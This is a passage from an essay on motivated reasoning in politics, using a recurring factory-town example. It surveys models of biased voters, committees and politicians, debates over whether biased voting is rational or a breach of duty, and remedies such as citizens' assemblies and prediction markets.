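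In principle, this town too could overcome its bias if citizens voted as if pivotal. If we extend Acharya and colleagues' calculation to a wish that everyone shares, about 99% of alarmed citizens in a town of 21 voters vote for regulation, even though each privately puts the chance of harm at 40%. They do so because a few alarmed citizens always vote against it, so an even split among the others reflects more alarming evidence than reassuring evidence.

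It is hard to imagine many real voters reasoning like this. Someone who thinks the factory is probably safe would have to vote to regulate it because of what a tied vote would imply about her neighbours' evidence. Caplan's voter doesn't think so carefully about an event with a 1 in 60 million chance. If she simply votes on her belief, this reasoning does nothing to reduce the bias that a shared wish causes in the result.

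### Voters who like to be right

Voters' desire to vote correctly can make the result worse. Midjord, Barraquer and Valasek (2021), in *When Voters Like to be Right*, study unbiased committee members who benefit when the committee decides correctly and get a further reward if their own vote is correct.

Suppose everyone knows that four in five factories are harmless, and each committee member has private evidence that is right 75% of the time. A member whose evidence suggests harm starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the factory is harmless. Her evidence divides these odds by 3, leaving 4 to 3, or a 57% chance that it is harmless. If members mainly want their own votes to be correct, they all vote against regulation, whatever their evidence. The committee is then right 80% of the time, the same as if its members had no private evidence. If they had all voted according to their own evidence, a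 large committee would almost always be right.

In a small committee, members with alarming evidence sometimes vote for regulation because they might decide the result. In a numerical example, Midjord and colleagues make the reward for a correct vote half as valuable as a correct decision, and members stop using their private evidence once the committee reaches 23 members. That size is within the range of the advisory committees that help the US Food and Drug Administration judge new drugs. In a national election, even a tiny reward is enough to make voters ignore their private evidence, since each voter is so unlikely to decide the result.

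The problem arises only when public information is stronger than private evidence. If only 60% of factories were harmless, a member with alarming evidence would think the factory was probably harmful and vote that way, so a large committee would get the answer right.

The citizens in Le Yaouanq's model, who enjoy voting for the policy they think best, would have the same problem even if they never denied a warning, and so would many conscientious voters. Someone who wants to be able to say that she voted for the right side will vote based on what everyone already knows, so her vote won't reflect anything she knows that others don't.

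A bias towards one's own evidence could solve this problem. To combine the two models, suppose each committee member's wish to believe her own evidence has a strength *w* of 0.2. A member with alarming evidence then puts the chance of harm at 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 43%, or 54%, and votes for regulation. She would do the same for any *w* above one-eighth. Each member would be right 75% of the time, compared with 80% if she had relied on public information, but a large committee would be right almost every time. So a bias that makes individuals less accurate can make their collective decision more accurate, provided it doesn't push them all in the same direction.

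### Judging a mayor

Elections also give politicians a reason to do their jobs well, which biased beliefs could weaken without changing who usually wins. Little and colleagues separate two effects of directional motives. *Divergence* means that voters with different preferences hold different beliefs about a politician. *Desensitisation* means that all voters react less to the politician's performance. They find that desensitisation is generally what harms accountability, even though people usually complain about divergence.

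A simple example, not taken from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose an adequate mayor scores 5 points and a good one, who does extra work, scores 7. Voters re-elect the mayor if his score minus 5 is higher than his challenger's appeal, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −5 to 5. An adequate mayor then has a 50% chance of re-election and a good one has a 70% chance. Suppose the mayor thinks the extra work is worth it only if it raises his chance by at least 15 percentage points. With unbiased voters, it raises his chance by 20, so he does the work.

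If desensitised voters notice only half of the improvement, his chance of winning rises to only 60%, and he doesn't do the work. Suppose instead that 40% of voters are fans who rate him 7 points too high, 40% are critics who rate him 7 points too low, and the other 20% are unbiased. The fans always vote for him and the critics never do, so the unbiased voters decide the election. His chance still rises from 50% to 70% if he does well, so he does the work.

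However, the mayor's average vote share rises only from 50% to 54%, whereas with unbiased voters it would rise to 70%. Little and colleagues warn against concluding from vote shares alone that voters have stopped holding the mayor to account. In their model, motivated reasoning always weakens the connection between performance and vote shares, but it doesn't necessarily reduce accountability.

Divergence is harmless in the example only because there are as many fans as critics. If fans were a majority, the mayor could neglect the factory and still win. Little and colleagues' result is therefore more reassuring about polarisation where elections are competitive than in towns that one party always wins.

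### What politicians offer

Voters can choose only from the policies politicians offer, and politicians know what voters want to believe. In Denter's model of climate policy, two candidates learn for certain whether climate change is mild or severe and care only about winning. Voters would rather not believe that climate change is severe if they expect to suffer badly even under the best policy.

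Suppose the danger is severe. A candidate who proposed a strict policy would lose to one who proposed a weak policy, because most voters have dismissed the warnings. Both candidates therefore propose the weak policy, even if they know the truth, and voters never get a choice. The voters' errors don't cancel out, because everyone wants the danger to be mild and their errors lean the same way.

Politicians who care about the climate as well as their careers might propose better policies. If a candidate values winning at *V* and the harm from the wrong policy at *β*, her best choice depends on what she expects her rival to propose. If she expects the strict policy, she can match it and win half the time, which is worth *V*/2 to her, or propose the weak policy and win for certain, which is worth *V* − *β*. When *V* is 3 and *β* is 2, matching is worth 1.5 and proposing the weak policy is worth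 1, so she proposes the strict one. But if she expects her rival to propose the weak policy, proposing the strict one would lose her the election, and the weak policy would be enacted anyway. Good intentions therefore make the right policy possible but don't guarantee it. A candidate who is much more popular than her rival can propose the strict policy and still win.

The outlook is better when severe climate change would do only moderate unavoidable harm and voters trust the government to act on the evidence. Voters expect the policy that fits their own evidence, so they want to believe that evidence, as Acharya and colleagues' voters do, and the majority votes correctly. The candidates know this and propose the right policy, so the voters' trust is self-fulfilling, as distrust can also be.

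Denter offers a first check with data from 19 countries. Countries where the share of people who trusted the government was 10 percentage points higher tended to score about 5 points higher on a 100-point index of climate performance. Adjusting for oil reserves and climate risk hardly changed this. But 19 countries is a very small sample, and trust might be higher where governments do well in general, whatever voters believe about the climate.

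Denter also suggests that words like "climate emergency" may backfire by making the future sound so bleak that people stop listening. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who said they cared a great deal about climate change fell from 44% in 2018 to 37% in 2023, as such language became more common. This is weak evidence, since the share was only 36% in 2016 and much else happened in those years, including a pandemic.

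Politicians can deceive themselves too. Little, Mack and Pepinsky model parties that want to believe the public agrees with them. Such a party proposes more extreme policies, which leads its opponent to do the same. When it does badly, it can blame an unfair election and keep believing that voters agree with it. Over repeated elections, the parties disagree more and more about whether the system is fair. They therefore learn less from losing than they should, and their errors may survive an election along with those of voters.

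### When the errors cancel

Midjord and colleagues derive a condition that helps explain why these models reach such different conclusions. In a large electorate, some people vote according to their evidence and others vote for the same side whatever they learn. Let *E* be the share who follow their evidence, *r* the chance that the evidence is right, and *O* and *S* the shares who always oppose or always support regulation. Leaving aside people who vote against their own evidence, a large electorate almost always chooses correctly if

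E(2r − 1) > |O − S|

The left-hand side is the evidence-led voters' margin for the correct option, and the right-hand side is the gap between the two committed groups. Suppose 40% of a town follows evidence that is right 80% of the time, 35% always opposes regulation and 25% always supports it. The evidence-led voters favour the correct option by 24 percentage points, which outweighs the gap of 10 points. If the factory is harmful, 57% vote to regulate it.

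Now suppose that 15% of the town stop following the evidence, dismiss every alarming study and always oppose regulation. Only 25% still follow the evidence, so their margin shrinks to 15 points. The gap between the committed groups grows to 25 points, so a harmful factory now escapes regulation with 55% of the vote. Each voter who switches both shrinks the evidence-led group and enlarges the group that always opposes regulation.

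As in Le Yaouanq's factory town, denial does this damage only among people whose votes depend on the facts. Most experiments report averages for whole parties, so they don't show how biased these voters are. If some of these voters err in one direction and some in the other, their errors could largely cancel. In Le Yaouanq's town, people can suppress only alarming news, so the moderates err only towards thinking the factory is safe, and their errors don't cancel.

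The condition also assumes that voters' evidence is independent once we know whether the factory is harmful. That is plausible when people each notice something different, such as a smell, a sick child or a dead fish, but much less plausible for tariffs or the climate, where most people get their evidence from the same few sources. If those sources are wrong, the voters who follow the evidence will make the same mistake, and the town would do better if some of them relied on their own observations instead.

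## Is the biased voter irrational, and what could make accuracy pay?

Suppose a harmful factory stays open because enough citizens talked themselves out of believing the alarming study. Calling those citizens irrational could mean two things, because there are two kinds of rationality. *Epistemic rationality* is believing what the evidence supports, and *instrumental rationality* is doing what best serves one's own goals, whatever they are. The psychologist Keith Stanovich used this distinction in Quillette (2017) to argue that Donald Trump's voters were no less rational than Hillary Clinton's.

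A citizen who dismisses a sound study because she dislikes its conclusion fails the epistemic test. She may still pass the instrumental one.

### The argument that bias can be rational

Different writers defend slightly different versions, but the core of the argument is this:

1. One vote almost never changes the result, so a false belief about policy hardly ever harms the person who holds it.
2. The belief can give her something she values, such as comfort, a flattering picture of herself or the approval of her friends.
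3. What she gains is worth more to her than what she can expect to lose.
4. It is instrumentally rational to form beliefs in whatever way best serves one's goals.
5. So it can be instrumentally rational for her to believe something that the evidence doesn't support.

For Caplan, the benefit is mostly pleasure. In an abstract reposted on the forum On the Nature of Things, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that political disagreement is so widespread, strong and persistent that irrationality explains it better than especially hard questions or a lack of evidence. But people can also disagree merely because they trust different sources, as the teacher and the engineer did about the factory.

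Kahan's version relies on other people's approval. Nothing an ordinary person believes about the climate will affect the climate, but holding the wrong opinion among her friends could have "devastating consequences, both material and psychic". Kahan calls this expressive rationality. He doubts that poor reasoning is to blame, because the people who scored highest on measures of careful thinking were the most polarised, though later studies have given that finding mixed support. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), disputes Kahan's use of the word "rational" and thinks Kahan could fairly say at most that "a little rationality is a dangerous thing".

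The philosopher Daniel Williams (2020), in *Motivated ignorance, rationality, and democratic politics*, adds a distinction that Downs's theory lacks. People sometimes stay ignorant because learning takes time, and sometimes because knowing would hurt, as when someone leaves a letter unopened for fear of bad news. Williams calls the second kind *motivated ignorance* and thinks it explains much of what voters get wrong, since many misinformed people follow politics closely and could easily find out more.

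Accurate beliefs can bring an altruistic voter more than the minuscule benefits Williams claims. On the earlier figures, a voter who values a stranger's dollar at 1% of her own should count a mistaken vote as costing her about $50, or $3,000 in a state as close as New Hampshire in 2016. Keeping all her friends might well be worth more than that to her, but the small thrill of despising bureaucrats probably isn't.

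Williams accepts that ignorance is instrumentally rational only if it responds to the person's interests, as her evidence presents them, and doesn't just happen to suit her. The experiments with shocks and losses cast doubt on whether biased voters meet this condition, because people deceived themselves about as much when a mistake lost them several pounds as when it lost them pennies. Many biased voters may therefore be lucky rather than rational, since their beliefs do them little harm but they would hold the same beliefs if the harm were greater.

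### Can people choose what they believe?

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objected that incentives can't explain false beliefs. He argued that believing something means taking it to be true, so people need no reward to believe what they think is true, and no reward could make them believe what they think is false. Caplan (2006), in *Why Not Irrationality*, read this as a claim that the idea of irrationality is incoherent.

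Friedman is right that people can't believe something at will, but incentives can still affect what they do before they reach a conclusion, such as how carefully they count dots or how long they keep reading. Caplan compares the process to driving, in which people brake at the right moment without reasoning about it. Williams points out that awareness comes in degrees. For example, a person who avoids a medical test may only dimly realise that she is afraid of the result.

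In *The very idea of rational irrationality*, the philosopher Spencer Paulson (2023) thinks the argument fails even if minds do work this way. If bias were the rational choice, a perfectly rational voter could knowingly choose it, and Paulson thinks she couldn't. He borrows an example from Pamela Hieronymi, in which a scientist who can detect intentions offers someone $100 to intend to jump from a third-storey window, whether or not he actually jumps. But to intend to jump is to have settled on jumping, and $100 isn't worth the broken bones, so he can't sensibly form the intention. Paulson argues that believing a policy is best similarly commits a voter to it, however unlikely her vote is to bring it about.

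Paulson rejects the obvious reply that intentions to jump usually lead to a jump, whereas political beliefs hardly ever lead to a policy. He thinks a commitment to something foolish is already a mistake, whatever happens next. But he does allow some useful false beliefs. If a seriously ill patient is more likely to recover when she expects to, it can be practically rational for her to expect it against the evidence, because her belief isn't about what to do.

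But the biased voter's belief isn't directly about what to do either. He believes that the emissions are harmless, which commits him to a policy only when combined with what he wants. The patient's optimism also commits her to things, such as booking a holiday for next year. Or someone might live under a dictator who imprisons anyone suspected of private doubts. If she could come to believe in the dictator's farm policy, it would be strange to tell her that this didn't serve her interests because it committed her to bad farming.

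Paulson does show that Caplan's position is awkward, because Caplan scolds voters for errors that he says are sensible for each of them to make. But the objection weakens Caplan's use of the word "rational" more than it weakens his prediction. People might still become more careful when mistakes hurt them, even if no perfectly rational person could knowingly choose to be careless.

### What one citizen gains and everyone loses

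A belief that suits each citizen can be bad for all of them. Suppose each of a town's 10,000 citizens gets comfort worth 1 from believing the factory is harmless, but is worse off by 4 if the town leaves it alone. The table shows how one citizen fares, ignoring the tiny chance that she decides the vote.

| | Most others accept the study | Most others deny it |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | 0 | −4 |
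| She denies it | 1 | −3 |

She is better off by 1 if she denies the study, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, each ends up at −3 instead of 0. Williams calls this a "tragedy of the epistemic commons", by analogy with herders who each gain by grazing one more animal on shared land, and together use up the grass.

Concern for the neighbours can lead citizens to give up denial. If one vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, a citizen's denial causes the whole town an expected loss of 40. Anyone who cares about a neighbour's loss at least 2.5% as much as her own should give up the comfort of denial, provided she recognises the harm it might do. The example also assumes that everyone finds the same belief comforting.

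### A duty to stay at home

The philosopher Jason Brennan doubted that one vote could matter much, but he still thinks people can do wrong by voting. In *Polluting The Polls* (2009), he argues that nobody has to vote, but those who do must not vote for harmful or unjust policies without sufficient reason. He thinks people should not take part in collectively harmful activities when they can easily avoid it, and bad voters can avoid it by not voting. A review of his later book, *The Ethics of Voting*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that voters don't have to be right, but their beliefs must be justified.

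The duty doesn't depend on one vote making a difference. Brennan likewise asks a driver not to add to air pollution, even though the driver can't clean the air by himself.

Arvan (2011), in *People Do Not Have a Duty to Avoid Voting Badly*, replies that abstaining isn't easy. A bad voter has to discover that she is one before she can stay home for that reason. She might need something like a university education to see what is wrong with her views, and then she could lose her friends and come to regret much of her life. Arvan compares this with one of Brennan's own examples, a policy that costs the American economy $33 billion. A degree costs more than each citizen's share of that loss, which Arvan puts at $200, although it is $110 with the 300 million citizens he assumes.

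The comparison isn't quite right, because a bad vote can harm everybody, not just one average citizen. With a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, a vote for that policy has an expected cost of $550. That is still less than the price of a degree, so Arvan is right that the duty can't require everyone to become an economist. But a voter who merely suspects that she hasn't been fair to the other side can stay home for free.

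A more serious problem is that the wrong people would stay at home. Brennan once explained his thesis to someone he considered a typical bad voter, who agreed that other people shouldn't vote. Brennan says he is describing what makes a vote wrong, not giving people a method for deciding whether to vote, and that bad voters do sometimes recognise themselves. But motivated bias makes that unlikely, because it makes people's own case look sound to them. If citizens who doubted their own judgement abstained and confident ones didn't, the electorate could easily become more biased.

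The principle may also imply more than Brennan wants. *Collective Harms from Bad Voting or Abstaining* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2010) raises the possibility that the principle would equally establish a duty to vote, since a country also suffers when well-informed citizens don't vote, and voting takes them little effort.

González-Ricoy (2012), in *Depoliticising the Polls*, objects that nobody can say neutrally what a bad vote is. A vote for closed borders looks xenophobic to a cosmopolitan, while a vote for open borders looks reckless to someone who puts the local community first, and countries hold votes precisely because people disagree about these questions. González-Ricoy concedes that ignorance is easier to identify than immorality. In principle, so is the fault of someone who dismisses a sound study because he dislikes regulation, since it doesn't depend on anybody's values. In practice,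 as the experiments on partisan reasoning showed, he is very hard to tell from someone who honestly distrusts the people who wrote the study.

### Blaming the company people keep

Williams leaves individual blame aside and looks at what makes knowledge painful. Sometimes the reason is private, as when a wife avoids evidence of an affair because she would have to leave if she found it. In politics, he thinks, the reason is often social. A group may treat a belief as a sign of membership and punish anyone who gives it up. Some members want to show off their loyalty, while others only want to avoid looking disloyal.

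On this view, people who shun a friend for changing her mind about the climate deserve some of the blame for what she believes. That seems fair, but friends can punish only what they hear, so she could accept the science and keep quiet. Social pressure therefore explains what people say more easily than what they privately think, unless pretending is so tiring or risky that believing is easier. Williams also grants rival explanations. For example, people may share their group's errors because they use membership to decide whom to trust, rather than because they fear punishment.

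### Talk that isn't belief

Perhaps voters often don't believe the partisan claims they make, which would leave no belief to call irrational. Hannon, in *Disagreement or Badmouthing*, argues that much partisan talk is closer to cheering at a basketball game than to stating facts, though he doesn't claim that political disagreement is mostly insincere. In one survey he discusses, more than a quarter of liberals agreed both that Barack Obama's policies had already produced a strong economic revival and that Republican laws had made a strong recovery impossible, compared with only 6% of conservatives. The two claims contradict each other, but someone could agree with both as a way of cheering for Obama.

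In *The Point of Political Belief*, Hannon and de Ridder go further and argue that political beliefs often don't aim at truth. If so, calling a partisan epistemically irrational would be like criticizing a sports fan for being enthusiastic regardless of his team's recent results. In *Political beliefs aren't really beliefs*, Traldi draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison, arguing that if people pick their politics as arbitrarily as their sports teams, we can hardly call them rational.

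Hannon relies heavily on Bullock and colleagues' payment experiments, in which partisan gaps shrank about twice as much as in the average study. Malka and Adelman call the evidence of insincerity on divisive subjects "limited and ambiguous". Hannon also counts people who make a convenient guess as not entirely sincere, although a guesser can be sincere.

One of his best examples supports the opposite view. Geoffrey Cohen showed people either a stingy or a generous welfare scheme, and Democrats and Republicans alike approved of either one if they thought their own party supported it. But they insisted that they had judged the scheme on its merits. People who are knowingly cheering don't think that, so Cohen's subjects look much more like Caplan's biased voters.

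Kahan reads the payment studies in the opposite way from Hannon. He thinks the unpaid, partisan answer is the real belief and the paid one is artificial, because nobody pays citizens for accuracy in ordinary life. Both could be right about different people, and which of them is right about a given voter matters for that voter's responsibility. A cheerleader, who knows the truth but gives the partisan answer, has misled a pollster if he votes on what he knows. If he votes the way he cheers, he has knowingly helped to harm his neighbours, which seems worse than being biased.

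### Giving fewer people a bigger say

If voters are careless because their votes hardly count, one remedy is to let fewer of them decide. A *citizens' assembly* is a group of ordinary people, often about 100, chosen largely by lottery. Over several days, the members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss what they heard and make recommendations.

In an evenly divided assembly of 99, each member has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote. In the earlier numerical example, an ordinary voter believes there is an 83% chance that the factory is harmless, when the accurate figure is 50%. A member of the assembly would believe 72%, and a member of a panel of 13, with a 23% chance of deciding, would believe 63%. Smaller panels therefore make members' beliefs more accurate, but they represent the town less well. Most real assemblies only advise, which weakens the incentive to be accurate.

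The limited evidence suggests that the discussion and the free information do more than the added power. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. Compared with a control group who stayed at home, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and disliked each other less. Participants in Fishkin's earlier events also tended to answer more factual questions correctly afterwards, which matters because opinions can converge without becoming more accurate. This fits Robbett and Matthews' finding that free information narrowed partisan gaps among voters.

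The mix of people in a discussion matters a great deal. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had liberals in Colorado talk with other liberals, and conservatives with other conservatives, which made both sides more extreme. Choosing participants by lottery guards against this only if people from both sides accept the invitation, and those who give up several days for politics may not be typical.

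These studies didn't vary how much influence each member had, so they can't show that influence itself makes people careful. Cowen would expect some members to hold their existing views more stubbornly, because they would have more pride at stake.

Romaniega Sancho would let everyone vote but give extra weight to voters who reason well, with no vote counting for less than one. Extra weight can make the group more accurate. Suppose two of five voters are right 90% of the time and the other three 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 88% of the time. If the better two each get three votes and the others get one, the group is right 93% of the time, which is better than either of the better two alone. But someone would have to write the test of good reasoning, and both parties would fight over it.

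### Betting on beliefs

A bet makes a person pay for her own mistake. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a candidate wins, so a price of 60 cents suggests roughly a 60% chance. Someone who buys at 60 cents out of loyalty, when the true chance is 40%, loses 20 cents on average.

Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five American presidential elections, and the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the market, because a poll measures opinion on the day it is taken and early leads tend to shrink. When Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien adjusted the polls for this, the polls did better than the market.

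Traders can stay biased even with money at risk. Robert Forsythe and colleagues found that traders in the 1988 Iowa market tended to buy shares in the candidate they preferred. They thought the price was still accurate because a minority of less biased traders largely set it. A market can therefore produce an accurate estimate without reducing anyone's bias, as long as the less biased traders have enough money. In the last two weeks of the 2012 campaign, a single trader on the Intrade market placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost millions of dollars. He may have expected Romney to win, or wanted to make him look stronger than he was.

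The economist Robin Hanson proposes to govern this way, having citizens "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". In the factory town, they would first vote on how to measure the town's welfare, perhaps by combining income and health. Traders would then bet on what that measure will be in five years if the town regulates the factory, and separately on what it will be if the town doesn't. Their bets would set a price for each case. If the price is clearly higher for regulation, the town regulates, and bets on what would happen without regulation are refunded. A citizen could still believe that the factory is harmless, but her belief would affect the decision only if she bet money on it.

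Election markets are an imperfect guide to whether this would work, because traders soon learn who won an election but never learn what a rejected policy would have done. The prices could also mislead. Suppose regulation lowers welfare by 2, but traders expect the town to regulate only in a boom, when welfare would otherwise be 70, and not in a slump, when it would be 50. The prices will then be 68 with regulation and 50 without it, so a policy that lowers welfare by 2 will appear to raise it by 18. Hanson would have the town follow the prices automatically, which reduces the problem because the decision then depends less on things the traders can't see.

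Bias could also shift to the vote on values. A strong opponent of regulation who can no longer win by disputing the science has good reason to argue that health should count for less.

### Solutions that opponents can accept

The remaining approach is to make the truth less unwelcome without changing voting. Campbell and Kay found that Republicans accepted a climate forecast more readily when it came with a free-market solution, so campaigners might do well to offer remedies that their opponents can tolerate. In Le Yaouanq's model, using the earlier figures, an opponent of regulation with a taste of 3 suppresses every warning about the factory. If the remedy were a filter that he minded no more than leaving the factory alone, his taste would fall to zero and he would suppress only one warning in five.

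Williams instead recommends keeping news of a problem apart from any particular solution. This is more honest when the best solution is still unclear. But it probably comes too late for climate change, because most people already associate the problem with regulation and will think of that unwelcome solution themselves. Where a belief has become a sign of loyalty to a group, Williams would rather see respected members of the group openly disagree with it. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, similarly argues that correct information isn't enough unless people can accept it without betraying their side.

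A solution that opponents of regulation accept also has to work. If only regulation would make the factory safe, advertising a useless filter might persuade them that the emissions are harmful, but their agreement would not make the factory any safer. The message could also make some supporters of regulation care less about the danger because a private company can fix it, since Kafka and colleagues found that people think a problem matters less when they dislike its proposed solution.
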